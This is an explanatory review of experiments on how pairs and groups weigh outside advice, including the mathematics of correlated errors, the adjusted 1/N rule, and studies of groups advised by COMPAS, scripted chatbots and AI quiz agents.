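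In the second calculation, Minson and Mueller asked how far each judge would have had to move toward the advice to reach the correct answer. When judge and adviser were both individuals or both pairs, the average was 50%, as it had to be, because neither side had an advantage. If a pair's estimate were worth two individual estimates, pairs advised by individuals should have needed to move about 33%, and individuals advised by pairs about 67%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 47.1%, neither significantly different from 50%. They add up to 100% and appear to be a single measurement expressed in two ways.

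Replacing the equal-weight benchmark with these numbers restores the 2012 conclusion. Pairs then fall short by 30 points when another pair advises them and by 34 when an individual does, while individuals fall short by 14 and 18 points respectively. On average, the pairs' shortfall is about twice as large.

The asymmetry that had pleased the critics also disappears. If a dependent pair's estimate is worth no more than one person's, judges were right to treat advice from pairs and individuals alike, and the pairs overrated their own joint estimate.

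### How dependence changes the right weight

The two sides disagree about one quantity, the correlation between the partners' errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of methods for merging predictions, traces the mathematics of this correlation, which predates the research on advice, to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on how to weight two forecasts to minimize the variance of the combined error.

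Suppose that each of *n* group members makes an estimate whose random error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Suppose also that the group's joint estimate behaves like the average of its members' estimates. The sum of the members' errors then contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

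Var(group) = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

Now the group hears an adviser and moves a share *w* of the way. If the adviser's error is unrelated to the group's, the final estimate has the error variance

(1 − *w*)² Var(group) + *w*² Var(adviser)

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

*w* = Var(group) / (Var(group) + Var(adviser))

This is the formula that Bednarik and Schultze give for a lone judge, with the group in the judge's place. For a pair, Var(group) is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. An adviser who is as able as each member has variance σ², and the best weight becomes

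*w* = (1 + ρ) / (3 + ρ)

At ρ = 0 this weight is one third, the equal-weight benchmark. At ρ = 1 it is one half, because two people who always make the same error are no more accurate together than one alone. A correlation of 0.5 gives 43%. The critics' position corresponds to ρ = 0, and the reply's is close to ρ = 1.

The correlation matters much more for larger groups. The table shows the best weight to give a single adviser who is as able as each member.

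| People in the group | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% | 43% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 29% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 25% | 35% | 50% |

Ten people with independent errors should hardly move their joint estimate toward one more opinion. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they should move it more than a third of the way, which is further than two people with independent errors should. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, state the general principle that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones. In the formula above, that number is *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. At a correlation of 0.5, ten members are equivalent to 1.8 independent people, and adding more members could not raise that number above two.

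### What the formula assumes

Some of these assumptions can fail without changing the best weight. A bias that the group and the adviser share, for example, adds the same amount to the expected squared error whatever weight the group gives the advice. It does make the choice of weight less important, because the weight then affects a smaller share of the total error.

The assumption that the adviser's error is unrelated to the group's needs more care. People who have read the same newspapers will tend to make similar mistakes, and that includes the adviser. If the adviser's error has covariance *C* with the group's, the best weight is

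*w* = (Var(group) − *C*) / (Var(group) + Var(adviser) − 2*C*)

If the errors of the two partners and the adviser all correlate equally at ρ, then *C* is ρσ², the numerator becomes σ²(1 − ρ)/2, and the denominator becomes 3σ²(1 − ρ)/2. The adviser's share is again one third, for any ρ below 1. So a background common to all three does not by itself justify giving the adviser more than an equal share. A larger share is justified when the partners' errors correlate more with each other than with the adviser's, as one would expect after the partners have talked without the adviser.

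The formula also treats guessing ten points too low as just as bad as guessing ten points too high. *Forecast combinations* cites work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights depend strongly on whether one kind of error is worse than the other, and by how much. Someone who loses far more by guessing too low than too high would want different weights. The percentages above are also calculated for an adviser who is exactly as good as each member.

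The last assumption is that a joint estimate behaves like an average. This is the one that Minson and Mueller's data put in doubt.

### How much is at stake

If shared bias is ignored, the formula shows how much variance the observed weights added under each side's view. An individual with an equally able adviser does best by moving 50% of the way toward the advice. Moving only 32.3% of the way, as the individuals did, leaves the variance of the final error 13% above the minimum. For a pair whose members err independently, moving 19.5% of the way, as the pairs did, leaves it 9% above the pair's own, lower minimum. On the critics' assumption, therefore, the pairs did slightly better than the individuals, relative to what they could have achieved. For a pair whose members always make the same errors, the same 19.5% leaves the variance 37% above the minimum.

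Pairs and individuals do equally badly when the partners' errors correlate at about 0.15. Above that, pairs lose more of the advice's potential benefit than individuals do. Two people who have just agreed on one estimate through discussion probably exceed that correlation, which favors the reply.

The calculation in the 2012 paper could not have settled the matter, because both sides would predict that the pairs gain from moving further. By the same arithmetic, if the pairs had moved 32.3% of the way instead of 19.5%, the variance would have fallen by 18% with fully dependent partners and by 8% with independent ones, for whom 32.3% is almost exactly right.

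### Why 52.9% points to harm from the discussion

The formula gives an equally able adviser a weight of at most 50%, however strongly the two partners' errors correlate. A weight of 52.9% would require a correlation of about 1.25, and no correlation can exceed 1. Taken literally, a best weight of 52.9% means that the pairs' estimates had an error variance about 12% larger than a single person's. Averaging the estimates of two equally able people cannot increase the error variance, even if the second person adds nothing. The discussion must have introduced new error or made the worse of two opinions prevail more often than it would by chance.

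One partner may speak first out of eagerness rather than knowledge, and the other may then adjust from that number. Or the two may talk each other into a figure that neither would have written down alone, as some of Sniezek's groups did when they chose numbers outside the range of their members' own estimates. Minson and Mueller said they could not tell from their data which process was at work.

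The figure did not differ significantly from 50%, so it is weak support for the literal reading. The pairs may have been exactly as good as individuals, or slightly better, as the comparison of first estimates suggests. It is also unclear what the figure measures. The letter describes it as the weight needed to reach the correct answer on each item. If Minson and Mueller limited those weights to between 0 and 1, as researchers usually do with the weight of advice, and then averaged them, the result is not the weight that minimizes overall error. For a pair with fully independent members and normally distributed errors, that average would be about 41%, not 33%. The observed 52.9% is still higher, but it is closer to the critics' position than the letter suggests.

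The comparison of errors is the stronger evidence, because there the difference was significant. Talking first made real pairs less accurate than the average of two people who had never met. How much of the advantage of a second person this destroyed depends on how much bias the two people shared. Without shared bias, averaging two people's estimates cuts the typical error by 29%. A lone participant's error would then have been about 49 on the letter's scale, and the pairs, at 40.4, would have kept more than half of the advantage. With a strong shared bias, averaging gains very little, and the pairs' 17% higher error could wipe out that gain. The nine questions had a bracketing rate of only 9%, which indicates considerable shared bias. Together with the pairs' negligible lead over individuals in the first round, this suggests that most of the advantage was lost.

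Minson and Mueller were therefore more convincing about their own pairs, although their critics were right that giving advice less weight is not proof of a mistake. The equal-weight benchmark suits people who have formed separate opinions before they meet, and the 2012 experiment included no such pairs. Minson told Knowledge at Wharton that having each person make an independent judgment first might be a remedy, and that they planned to study it. Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017) found in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* that pairs who did not make independent judgments first were less accurate on every type of task, because they considered a narrower range of estimates. In 2019, Schultze and colleagues tested whether pairs who do make independent judgments first also use advice differently.

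## Replications and a rule for larger groups, 2018 to 2022

The 2013 dispute was about whether a pair's joint estimate is worth two opinions or one. Later experiments found that talking can make an estimate better or worse, depending on the question and on whether the partners wrote down their own answers first. They also found that pairs take about the same amount of advice either way.

### When talking makes an estimate better

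*The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, by Minson and colleagues, compared the estimates that pairs reached by talking with the average of two people's separate estimates. Talking could produce more accurate estimates than averaging on questions with a wide range of possible answers. On questions whose answers have natural limits, such as percentages, pairs who wrote down separate estimates before talking did about as well as the average. Talking before making separate estimates reduced accuracy on both kinds of question.

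The advantage on open-ended questions came from preventing or removing very large errors. Suppose two people estimate the speed of sound in air, which is about 343 metres per second. One says 300 and the other says 30,000. The average is 15,150, which is far too high even though one estimate was close. If they talk, the first person can correct the error by pointing out that at 30,000 metres per second, thunder would arrive almost together with the lightning. Percentages leave less room for such corrections, because no estimate can be off by more than 100 points.

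Groups may also do better when they work out an answer instead of trading guesses. Joaquin Navajas and co-authors analysed over 1,000 group discussions in online text chatrooms. In their first study, with 500 participants, groups that did more to break a problem into parts and estimate each part made smaller errors.

In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) looked for a way to predict whether a particular discussion would help. They observed 211 teams in 969 face-to-face discussions of questions about distances, historical dates and stock prices. Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton that participants typed in an estimate of, say, the diameter of Neptune, turned their chairs around, talked with a few others for two or three minutes and then typed in a new estimate. They did not have to agree. The researchers compared each team's average estimate before and after the discussion.

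Confidence rose in about 90% of cases, but the average estimate became more accurate in only about 55% to 60%. Individual members may have improved more often, because the average of several separate estimates is already hard to beat. Even so, a team's feeling that the discussion had helped was a poor indicator of whether it had.

Discussions were more likely to help when the members who were most confident beforehand were also the most accurate. Silver and colleagues call this collective confidence calibration. They think it matters because groups usually listen to their most confident member, which works well if that person knows the most. It doesn't depend on the group's overall level of confidence, so a team of hesitant people can be well calibrated as long as the least hesitant one has the best answer.

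Practicing together may help people rate their own competence more accurately. *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* reports that these ratings are usually so uninformative that weighting people's estimates by them does worse than a plain average. After participants discussed some unrelated problems in a group, their ratings matched their accuracy better, and weighting by them became more useful.

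None of these groups received an outside opinion. But if the members of a pair feel that a bad discussion helped them as much as a good one, they have little basis for judging when they need advice. In 2019, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt tested whether pairs still take more advice when their own estimate is worse.

### Three studies of pairs receiving advice

Schultze and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 303 pairs and 194 individuals. The first, with 299 students, replicated the 2012 experiment, including its nine percentage questions and its dependent pairs, and added six open-ended questions. In a pretest, people had guessed too high about as often as too low on three of the new questions, while nearly everybody had erred in the same direction on the other three. A second person should help a great deal on the first three, where errors can cancel, and much less on the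 others.

Individuals gave the advice an average weight of 0.36, and pairs gave it 0.23. The table shows these weights by type of question, along with the errors of the first estimates. For the open-ended questions, the errors are percentages of the true value, based on each judge's median error over the three questions.

| Questions | Error, individuals | Error, pairs | Weight, individuals | Weight, pairs |
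|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages from 2012 | 15.8 points | 15.8 points | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Open-ended, little shared bias | 56% | 32% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Open-ended, strong shared bias | 282% | 191% | 0.39 | 0.27 |

On the percentage questions, pairs were no more accurate than individuals, so they needed advice just as much. The gap between pairs and individuals in the weight they gave advice should therefore have nearly vanished, but it was 12 points, the same as on the questions with strong shared bias, where pairs were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not expected pairs to be more accurate on the biased questions, since averaging two errors in the same direction barely improves accuracy. The result suggests that partners talked each other out of some very bad answers.

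With only three questions of each new type, the study could have missed a modest adjustment. The pairs were more confident than individuals on every type of question, especially those with little shared bias, where they had the best reason to be (2.87 against 2.32 on the five-point scale). So the pairs may have had some sense of when working together had helped, but made little use of it when they received advice.

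The first study changed only the questions. All the pairs had worked in the same way, and pairs whose members form separate opinions might treat advice differently. In the second study, Schultze and colleagues therefore compared 50 dependent pairs, 50 independent pairs and 50 individuals. They took the advice from 50 individuals in the first study and gave each adviser's answers to one judge of each kind, so all three kinds received the same advice on average.

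Individuals gave the advice a weight of 0.31, dependent pairs 0.21 and independent pairs 0.19. The two kinds of pair did not differ reliably in the weight they gave it, and they were about equally confident.

The dependent pairs' first estimates were not reliably worse than those of the independent pairs. On the percentage questions, their mean error was 15.2 points, against 15.3 for the independent pairs and 17.1 for individuals. Over all fifteen questions, their accuracy fell between that of independent pairs and individuals and did not differ significantly from either. The study therefore showed that pairs treat advice alike whether or not they first write down separate estimates, but it couldn't show that this was a mistake, because that would have required the dependent pairs to make worse first estimates.

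The third study used the same three kinds of judge, again 50 of each. Individuals gave advice a weight of 0.30, dependent pairs 0.23 and independent pairs 0.21. This time the mean errors on the percentage questions were 15.8 points for individuals, 14.3 for dependent pairs and 13.1 for independent pairs, and these differences were all significant. The dependent pairs had more to gain from advice than the independent pairs, but they did not give it reliably more weight.

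Schultze and colleagues had also replaced the six open-ended questions with nine, such as the diameter of the earth, that most people answer well but a few get badly wrong. They expected pairs to catch the wild guesses and beat even the average of two separate estimates, as in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*. Instead, individuals and both kinds of pair were almost equally accurate. Pairs still gave advice less weight than individuals did.

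The researchers' measure of accuracy may have hidden the benefit they were looking for. They took each judge's median error over the nine questions so that a single extreme mistake would not dominate the result. But a person who is off by a factor of a hundred on one question can have nearly the same median as someone who is not. If talking mainly removes errors of that size, it will hardly change the median. The open-ended results are therefore only weak evidence against *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*. They are also weaker evidence than they appear that pairs had no good reason to be confident on these questions.

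### How much advice the pairs should have taken

Schultze and colleagues then pooled the percentage questions from all three studies. The mean error was 14.19 points for independent pairs, 15.28 for dependent pairs and 16.15 for individuals, and all three differed significantly from one another. Talking first made pairs less accurate, as Minson and Mueller had said, but they were still more accurate than individuals. The right weight for a dependent pair to give advice therefore lies between the two positions of 2013. Schultze and colleagues also conclude that dependent pairs should take somewhat less advice than individuals and more than independent pairs.

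The formula for dependent opinions gives a rough estimate of where in between the best weight lies. Dependent pairs beat individuals by 0.87 points and independent pairs beat them by 1.96, so the dependent pairs got about 44% of the possible benefit. If the same share applies to the random part of their errors, their estimates are as good as an average of two estimates whose errors correlate at about 0.56. The best weight for an equally able adviser is then (1 + 0.56) / (3 + 0.56), or about 44%.

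The next table sets this beside the average weights from the second and third studies, which had all three kinds of judge.

| Judge | Mean error | Weight given | Best weight | Given as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 16.15 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Dependent pair | 15.28 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 50% |
| Independent pair | 14.19 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 60% |

Independent pairs, whose members had formed separate opinions, discounted advice to the same degree as individuals, so on this measure the critics' claim that groups are no more stubborn than individuals was right about them. Dependent pairs discounted advice more, because they took about as little of it as independent pairs did but needed more. If shared bias is ignored, the weights in the table imply that the variance of the final error was about 8% above its minimum for independent pairs, 15% for individuals and 19% for dependent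 pairs. Dependent pairs lost more accuracy than individuals, but the difference is much smaller than the raw weights of 0.22 and 0.31 suggest.

The figure of 44% is probably too low. Averaging two estimates reduces the error only when one is too high and the other too low, which was true of just 9% of random pairings on the percentage questions. The reduction then equals the smaller of the two errors. For averaging alone to produce the independent pairs' lead of 1.96 points, that smaller error would have had to be about 22 points, and a typical error was only 16. Some of their lead must have come from discussion, perhaps because partners who had both guessed too low recognized the better guess. Discussion can in this way reduce a bias that the pair shares with the adviser without reducing the pair's random error. If the dependent pairs also improved this way, they should have given advice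 a weight closer to 50%.

Writing down separate estimates first made the pairs more accurate but no more open to advice. If anything, the independent pairs took slightly less. Underusing advice hurt their accuracy less than it hurt the other pairs' because they had less to learn from it.

### Why pairs hold back

The 2012 paper explained the pairs' resistance to advice by their greater confidence. In the later studies, pairs were again more confident than individuals, by about 0.29 points on the five-point scale. But when Schultze and colleagues pooled the data, confidence accounted for only about 10% of the gap in the weight of advice, and that share was barely distinguishable from zero. The indirect effect through confidence was not significant in either the second or the third study alone.

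A crude measure of confidence would make the path look weaker than it is. Two people can both choose "3" on the scale with quite different levels of confidence, so some of the missing 90% may be confidence that the scale didn't pick up. Still, pairs and individuals with the same rating differed almost as much as pairs and individuals in general, so the rating would have to be a very poor measure for the original explanation to hold.

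Schultze and colleagues propose that pairs work from a general belief that two heads are better than one. On this account, pairs understand that an outside opinion adds less to two opinions than to one. But they do not notice when their own two opinions have stopped being independent, because people are rarely aware that a number mentioned early on has pulled their estimate towards it, or that everyone shares their bias. Schultze and colleagues also propose that the usual reluctance to take advice affects pairs and individuals equally.

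Under the equal-weight benchmark, a pair should give one adviser two thirds of the weight that an individual does. If reluctance reduces both weights by the same proportion, the ratio stays at two thirds. Schultze and colleagues therefore predicted the pairs' weight in each study by multiplying the individuals' average by two thirds. They predicted 0.24 and observed 0.23 in the first study, 0.19 and 0.18 in the second, and 0.20 and 0.22 in the third. Across all three studies, the average deviation was −0.0004, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.011.

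The interval is too narrow because, as Schultze and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation treats the individuals' average as exact when it is an estimate. The adviser was also a pair in half of the first study's conditions, where equal weighting implies a ratio of three quarters. Even so, two thirds describes what pairs did on average well, and it is close to the ratio in the 2012 data.

The belief is an inference from that ratio, since the studies did not ask participants how much they thought a second person added. The same ratio could arise without anyone considering the value of a second opinion. Suppose a lone judge is willing to revise an estimate in two cases out of three, and a pair revises only if both partners are willing. If one partner's willingness is unrelated to the other's, the pair revises in four cases out of nine. That is two thirds as often as the individual, so the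 pair's average weight on advice is also two thirds of the individual's.

The two explanations could be distinguished by how far pairs move toward the advice when they do move. If pairs need both partners' consent, they should ignore advice more often than individuals but move just as far when they use it. If they value advice less, they should also move a shorter distance. Schultze and colleagues analysed average weights, which they note may not describe what a given pair did on a given question.

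### Whether judges count the advisers

If people understand that two opinions are worth more than one, they should also take more advice from a pair than from an individual. In the 2012 experiment and the first study of 2019, they did not reliably take more advice from pairs.

*Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* had found more sensitivity in individual judges. In its four studies, participants moved further towards the opinion of a group than towards that of an individual. The size of the group made only a modest difference.

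Fernandez-Duque (2019) measured a similar effect in *Lay statistics and advice taking*. 172 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs, then saw an estimate that supposedly came from either one other participant or the average of three. Everyone saw the same number, but they gave it a weight of 0.35 when it supposedly came from one person and 0.43 when it supposedly came from three. In a second experiment with facts about the world, the weights were 0.42 and 0.50. Weighting each person's estimate equally would have raised the weight from 0.50 to 0.75, so the increase of 0.08 in both experiments was about a third of what it should have been.

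Participants who did better on a short test of the relevant statistics were no more sensitive to the number of advisers when they revised their own estimates. In the test, 86% recognized that the average of three forecasts is likely to be closer to the truth than a single forecast. Another question asked them to combine their own guess that a tree is 150 feet tall with three friends' average guess of 190. Only 41% chose 180, which counts all four people equally.

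Schultze, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *How people use information about the number and distribution of judgments*, found no evidence that judges took the number of advisers into account. The judges received advice from two, four or eight people, either as one combined estimate or as a list of separate ones. Some saw the combined estimate labelled as one person's. Yaniv (2012) describes the same tendency in earlier work, where the total weight judges gave to other people's opinions hardly changed with the number of opinions.

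Schultze and colleagues noted that their 2019 result did not fit Mannes's and might call for further research. The findings conflict less than they appear to. If judges respond a third as strongly as equal weighting implies, going from one adviser to two should raise the weight an individual gives to advice by only about five points. The first study of 2019 had about 47 individuals for each kind of adviser, and the weights they gave to advice on the percentage questions had a standard deviation of 16 points, so an experiment of that size would often miss a five-point effect. Judges also had some reason to give pairs little extra weight on those questions, since the advising pairs had talked first and were hardly more accurate than individuals.

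How advice is presented seems to matter more than how many people it comes from. In the 2022 experiment, judges took less advice when they saw the separate estimates than when they saw one combined number, though they ended up about equally accurate. Only the separate estimates show judges where their own first estimate falls among the advisers' estimates. Judges near the middle took the least advice, which was reasonable because their first estimates were also the most accurate.

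In *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate*, Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt suggest that a single average is more persuasive because judges who see only the average underestimate how much the advisers disagreed. In an experiment with 280 participants, people again gave more weight to combined advice, but the difference was smaller when they also saw the range of the advisers' estimates. In a second experiment, 284 participants guessed the range and underestimated it. This may partly explain why groups had more influence than individuals in the earlier studies, because Mannes gave judges an average without any information about the spread, as *How wise is the crowd?* (2025) points out.

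These results fit poorly with the idea that pairs give advice less weight because they understand the value of another opinion. Pairs reduced the weight of advice by just the amount that having two opinions of their own would justify, but judges hardly increased it when the advice came from two people. People may count opinions only when doing so favors their own estimate. Alternatively, pairs may never have been counting, and something like mutual consent may have produced the same average weight.

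### The adjusted 1/N rule

Schultze and colleagues extended their account of pairs to groups of any size. For a group of *N* members with one adviser, the equal-weight benchmark is 1/(*N* + 1). People fall short of that benchmark, and the rule takes the size of the shortfall from individuals. If they give some piece of advice a weight of 0.30 where equal weighting calls for 0.50, they give it 0.30/0.50, or 60%, of what it should get. Assuming that groups discount by the same proportion, the predicted weight is

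weight = [1/(*N* + 1)] × [individual weight / 0.50]

The formula gives the individual weight for one person and two thirds of that weight for a pair. Schultze and colleagues had tested the result for pairs, but the formula's predictions for larger groups are extrapolations.

The table gives the predictions for an individual weight of 0.30 and shows where a group that starts at 40 would end up after hearing an adviser say 60. The last column uses the formula for dependent opinions to give the best weight if the members' errors correlate at 0.5 and the adviser is as able as each member.

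| Members | Equal weight | Predicted weight | Final estimate | Best weight at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 46.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 44.0 | 43% |
| 5 | 17% | 10% | 42.0 | 38% |
| 8 | 11% | 7% | 41.3 | 36% |

If an individual gives advice a weight of 39%, the average that Bailey and colleagues found across the field, the predicted weights are 26% for a pair, 13% for a group of five and 9% for a group of eight.

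A group of eight that follows the rule gives a single adviser a weight of only 7%. How much this harms accuracy depends almost entirely on how independent the members' errors are. If the errors are unrelated, the group is already so accurate that using 7% instead of the optimal 11% adds only 2% to the variance of the final error. If the errors correlate at 0.5, a weight of 7% leaves the variance 37% higher than it could be. The formula has no term for this correlation because Schultze and colleagues assume that groups don't notice it.

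No one seems to have published a test of the rule on groups of three or more. Schultze and colleagues called for such a test, noting that pairs may be a poor guide because, unlike larger groups, they cannot have a majority and a minority.

The group's decision rule could have a large effect. Take again a person who is willing to revise in two cases out of three and gives advice an average weight of 30%. If a group of five needed everyone's consent to change its estimate, it would give advice a weight of about 6%. If a majority were enough, the group would revise more often than one person does, and the weight would rise to about 36%. A group that decides by majority might therefore take more advice than an individual, which is the opposite of everything found in pairs. The adjusted 1/N rule predicts a weight of 10% for a group of five. It agrees with the consent rule on pairs, so the 2019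 studies can't show which of the two to use for a board of eight.

The participants were also a narrow sample. They were university students, with an average age of about 24, who answered general-knowledge questions for small sums of money. They had no position to defend and had not spent months working on the questions. Each question had a numerical answer that the researchers could look up. The results therefore apply better to estimates, such as next year's sales, than to choices between two strategies, where moving 20% of the way towards the advice may have no meaning.

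The judges could not ask their advisers questions either. Schultze and colleagues think pairs might judge advice better than individuals if they could ask questions, since two people may come up with more revealing ones. *Two to Tango* gives this slight support, since discussion helped partners who had first written questions about each other's numbers. But those questions were about a partner's estimate, which each person had to reconcile with their own anyway.

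## Groups advised by AI, 2023 to 2026

In the experiments with human advisers, pairs moved about two thirds as far towards advice as individuals did. In an early experiment with an AI adviser, by contrast, groups followed the advice more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Later studies have not settled whether groups follow AI advice more than individuals do. Several tested only groups, and one that also tested individuals had just seven groups.

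### Predicting who will reoffend

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The defendants were real people from Broward County, Florida, and the researchers knew whether each had reoffended. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and number of earlier crimes, and a yes-or-no prediction based on COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to assess defendants.

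Participants first practiced on eight defendants and learned the true outcome after each one, so they could see that COMPAS was right about five of the eight. They then judged six more defendants without feedback, either alone or in a group. Group members discussed each case in a text chatroom and could not move on until they had all chosen the same answer. Each participant earned 40 cents for every correct final prediction.

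The table shows the results for 93 individuals and 92 groups. Over-reliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.45). Groups agreed with COMPAS more often than individuals did whether it was right or wrong, which helped their accuracy in the first case and hurt it in the second. They were no better than individuals at telling when it was right. Groups agreed with it 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and individuals 10 points more often. COMPAS was right for 56.7% of the defendants in the pool from which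 the six cases came, so a participant who always copied it would have been about as accurate as the groups or the individuals.

After each case, participants rated their confidence in the final answer from 1 to 5. Individuals were much less confident when they had gone against COMPAS, but group members were not. Among those who had correctly rejected its prediction, group members averaged 4.09 and individuals 3.81. Chiang and colleagues consider this higher confidence potentially useful because the answers were correct. Overall, group members were not reliably more confident than individuals, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether confidence makes groups resist an AI's advice.

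In the chat logs, some groups opened with the program's prediction and spent the discussion arguing for or against it. In others, a member who had already formed a view cited the prediction in support. When members could not persuade one another, they sometimes used the prediction as a tiebreaker. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Some groups never mentioned the prediction.

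### How much of the agreement was influence

The figures of 73% and 60% are not weights of advice, because they include answers people would have given without the program. Even someone who answered by tossing a coin would agree with COMPAS half the time. Chiang and colleagues showed its prediction before anyone had judged the case, so they had no first answers to compare with the final ones. They also had no groups working without the program. Discussion may have led groups to the same answers as COMPAS without their following its advice, for example by drawing attention to the facts behind its score.

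Groups also saw the prediction more often. Everyone saw it beside the defendant's details, but a "risk analysis bot" repeated it in the first message of each group's chatroom. Individuals had no chatroom. This repetition could explain some of the gap between groups and individuals.

Chiang and colleagues planned groups of three, but 43 of the 92 groups had only two members after somebody dropped out or the system removed one for inactivity. Of the 93 participants who worked alone, 22 had been assigned to the group condition, but no group had formed for them. This reassignment is unlikely to explain the result, because participants in the two conditions had performed similarly in the practice round.

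The two-person groups matter more, because two people can split evenly. A simple calculation shows how much this could contribute. Suppose each person would agree with COMPAS 60% of the time, as the individuals did, and that members' answers are independent. A group of three that goes with its majority then agrees with COMPAS in

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65%

of cases. Two people both side with COMPAS in 36% of cases and split in 48%. If they settle every split by going with the program, they agree with it in 84% of cases. For 49 groups of three and 43 groups of two, the average is 74%, very close to the observed 73%. The same calculation gives 77% agreement when COMPAS is right and 65% when it is wrong, and the groups' actual figures were 76% and 68%.

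In this calculation, members trust the program no more than they would alone, so all of the extra agreement comes from how they settle their differences.

Tiebreaking explains the result less well than the close match suggests. Members who look at the same facts tend to agree, which leaves fewer splits to settle, and groups surely did not defer to the program on every split. Chiang and colleagues also used participants' earlier predictions to measure how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each person. Groups whose members differed more on this measure relied on COMPAS less, whereas tiebreaking should have made them rely on it more. The analysis was exploratory and measured disagreement indirectly, so tiebreaking may still explain part of the gap. Comparing groups by size would be a better test, since the calculation predicts 84% agreement for groups of two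 and 65% for groups of three.

### When people answer before they see the AI's advice

An experiment can separate influence from agreement by recording an answer before the advice arrives. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, did this with master's students in Milan, who solved 19 logic puzzles with four answer options each. The students believed they were consulting a chatbot like ChatGPT, but the researchers had written its answers and explanations in advance. Its answers were correct on 13 puzzles (68%), including the first nine, which were meant to build trust before the errors began.

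The students first answered each puzzle alone. Then 22 of them saw the chatbot's answer and decided by themselves, while the others worked in teams of four. Some teams saw the chatbot's answer and then discussed the puzzle for two minutes. The other teams discussed it for one minute, agreed on an answer, saw the chatbot's answer, and had another minute to decide on a final answer.

Wrong answers from the chatbot misled teams significantly less often than they misled individuals. Teams therefore showed less over-reliance, the reverse of what Chiang and colleagues had found. Teams and individuals did not differ reliably in under-reliance, measured by how often they held on to a wrong answer when the chatbot was right.

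This result rests on very little data. Natali and colleagues report six teams, but their statistics only make sense with seven. With seven teams and six wrong answers from the chatbot, there were 42 occasions when it could have misled a team, and on many of them the team was already wrong. A few teams with one strong puzzle solver each could have produced the difference.

Teams could also have over-relied less on the chatbot without giving it less weight. When an explanation is convincing but wrong, any of a team member's three colleagues might be able to show why it fails, whereas a person working alone has only their own reasoning to check it. The teams that discussed each puzzle first did use the chatbot's advice. Together they made 32 errors in 76 attempts before they saw its answers and 19 afterwards, so their accuracy rose from 58% to 75%. The teams that saw the chatbot's answer before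 talking finished at 79%, and the individuals at 69%.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of teams that commit to an answer first. It reports two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, a team chose two AI agents from a pool that other participants had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the players conferred and agreed on an answer. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, and agreed on a final answer.

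The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. After seeing both agents' answers, the teams were right 81.7% of the time. If they had always chosen the better of the two agents on each question, which nobody could do in practice, they would have been right only 77.6% of the time.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take a correct answer from an agent, and gave up a correct answer of their own for an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time. Under-reliance was the more common error, as in most research on advice from people, but both rates are much lower than those in the reoffending experiment. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this gap. Players asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine can check that nitrogen fits, but nothing in a defendant's file can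 confirm that the person will reoffend.

The quiz teams also had no answer, or no confidence in their answer, on about half of the questions. They adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time in these cases, which shows that a group will readily take advice when it knows that it is unsure. These cases are a poor comparison for the advice experiments, in which every pair had to commit to an estimate.

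### Early advice carries more weight

Groups seem to use advice less when they have already agreed on an answer. In the puzzle experiment, the teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the chatbot's were misled less often than the teams that saw it first, but they also missed more of its correct answers. Natali and colleagues suspect that the discussion had hardened the teams' views. Another reason may be that these teams had only one minute to consider the chatbot's answer, while the others had two. With three or four teams in each condition, the experiment was too small to show which mattered more.

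*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, tested the question more directly in two laboratory experiments. Teams worked on a prediction task and received an algorithm's advice earlier or later. They adopted early advice more readily, which made them more accurate in the first experiment, but they also put less effort into working out together which factors drove the outcome. The second experiment varied the algorithm's quality. When it was poor, early advice made the teams perform worse because they relied on it more and had done less thinking of their own.

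Minson and Mercier both expected the timing of advice to matter for pairs, but it also matters for people who decide alone. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched videos from the television show Golden Balls, in which contestants talk and then decide whether to cooperate, and predicted what the contestants would decide. An algorithm flagged some videos as likely to end in cooperation or betrayal. Participants relied significantly more on flags they saw before the video than on flags they saw after it.

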